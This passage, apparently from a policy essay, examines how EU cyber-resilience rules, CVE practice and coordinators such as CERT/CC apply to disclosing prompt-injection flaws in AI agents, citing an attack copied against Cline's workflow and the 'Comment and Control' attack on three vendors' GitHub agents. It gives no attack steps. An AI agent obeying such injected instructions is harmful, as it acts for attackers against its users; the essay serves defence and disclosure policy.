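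If an installed agent needs its vendor's own remote processing to perform one of its functions, the Act covers that processing too. This should include a lab's model when the lab's installed agent depends on it. But the Act excludes cloud services designed outside the product maker's responsibility, so it may not cover a model that a small vendor rents from a lab. A weakness shared by many models could easily fall into this gap. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the Commission may later publish guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act.

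In Europe, the national team that receives a report normally passes it on to its counterparts in other affected countries. Under one exception in a regulation by the European Commission (2026), the team can briefly hold the report back, but must share it if no effective mitigation is available within 72 hours. Three days would often be too short for a researcher's first report to a vendor, but the principle suits prompt injection well because it permits secrecy only while a useful repair is expected soon.

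The rules that start in December 2027 could affect agents much more. Products will have to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. The Commission accepts that vendors can't eliminate all risk, according to Orrick, so the rules probably don't forbid every agent that its maker admits attackers can hijack, even though a literal reading might suggest they do. Vendors have to reduce risk to an appropriate level, which they can't base on their own risk tolerance or costs. If available measures aren't enough, they may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. A regulator could use this to demand the kind of limits on agents that the NCSC and many practitioners recommend, although nobody has yet tested that interpretation.

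### What would have changed the outcome

Cline's users would have benefited most from a coordinator such as CERT/CC. If CERT/CC had received Khan's report in early January and managed to reach the company, Cline could have removed the workflow before anyone copied the attack later that month. Even if the EU's reporting duty had been in force, the early warning it requires would have come too late, because vendors have 24 hours to send it and the unauthorised version was available for only eight.

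Comment and Control was an attack on three companies' GitHub agents. Teams still using an old version of Anthropic's tool needed an advisory with a CVE, which their scanners could have picked up. The CVE Program's rules recommend public disclosure and a CVE when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk, but do not require either. Requiring both would have helped these teams more than a shared reporting form or better legal protection, since Guan had already reached all three vendors and was able to publish.

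The EU's reporting duty would not have helped them, because a good-faith researcher found the flaw and nobody had established that criminals were using it. From December 2027, vendors covered by the Act will also have to publish details of a vulnerability once they have released a security update for it. If the Act covered the tool, such a rule might have forced Anthropic to announce its repair when it blocked one of the commands Guan had used. A vendor that changed only its documentation would not have released a security update, so its existing users might still have to rely on the researcher to warn them.
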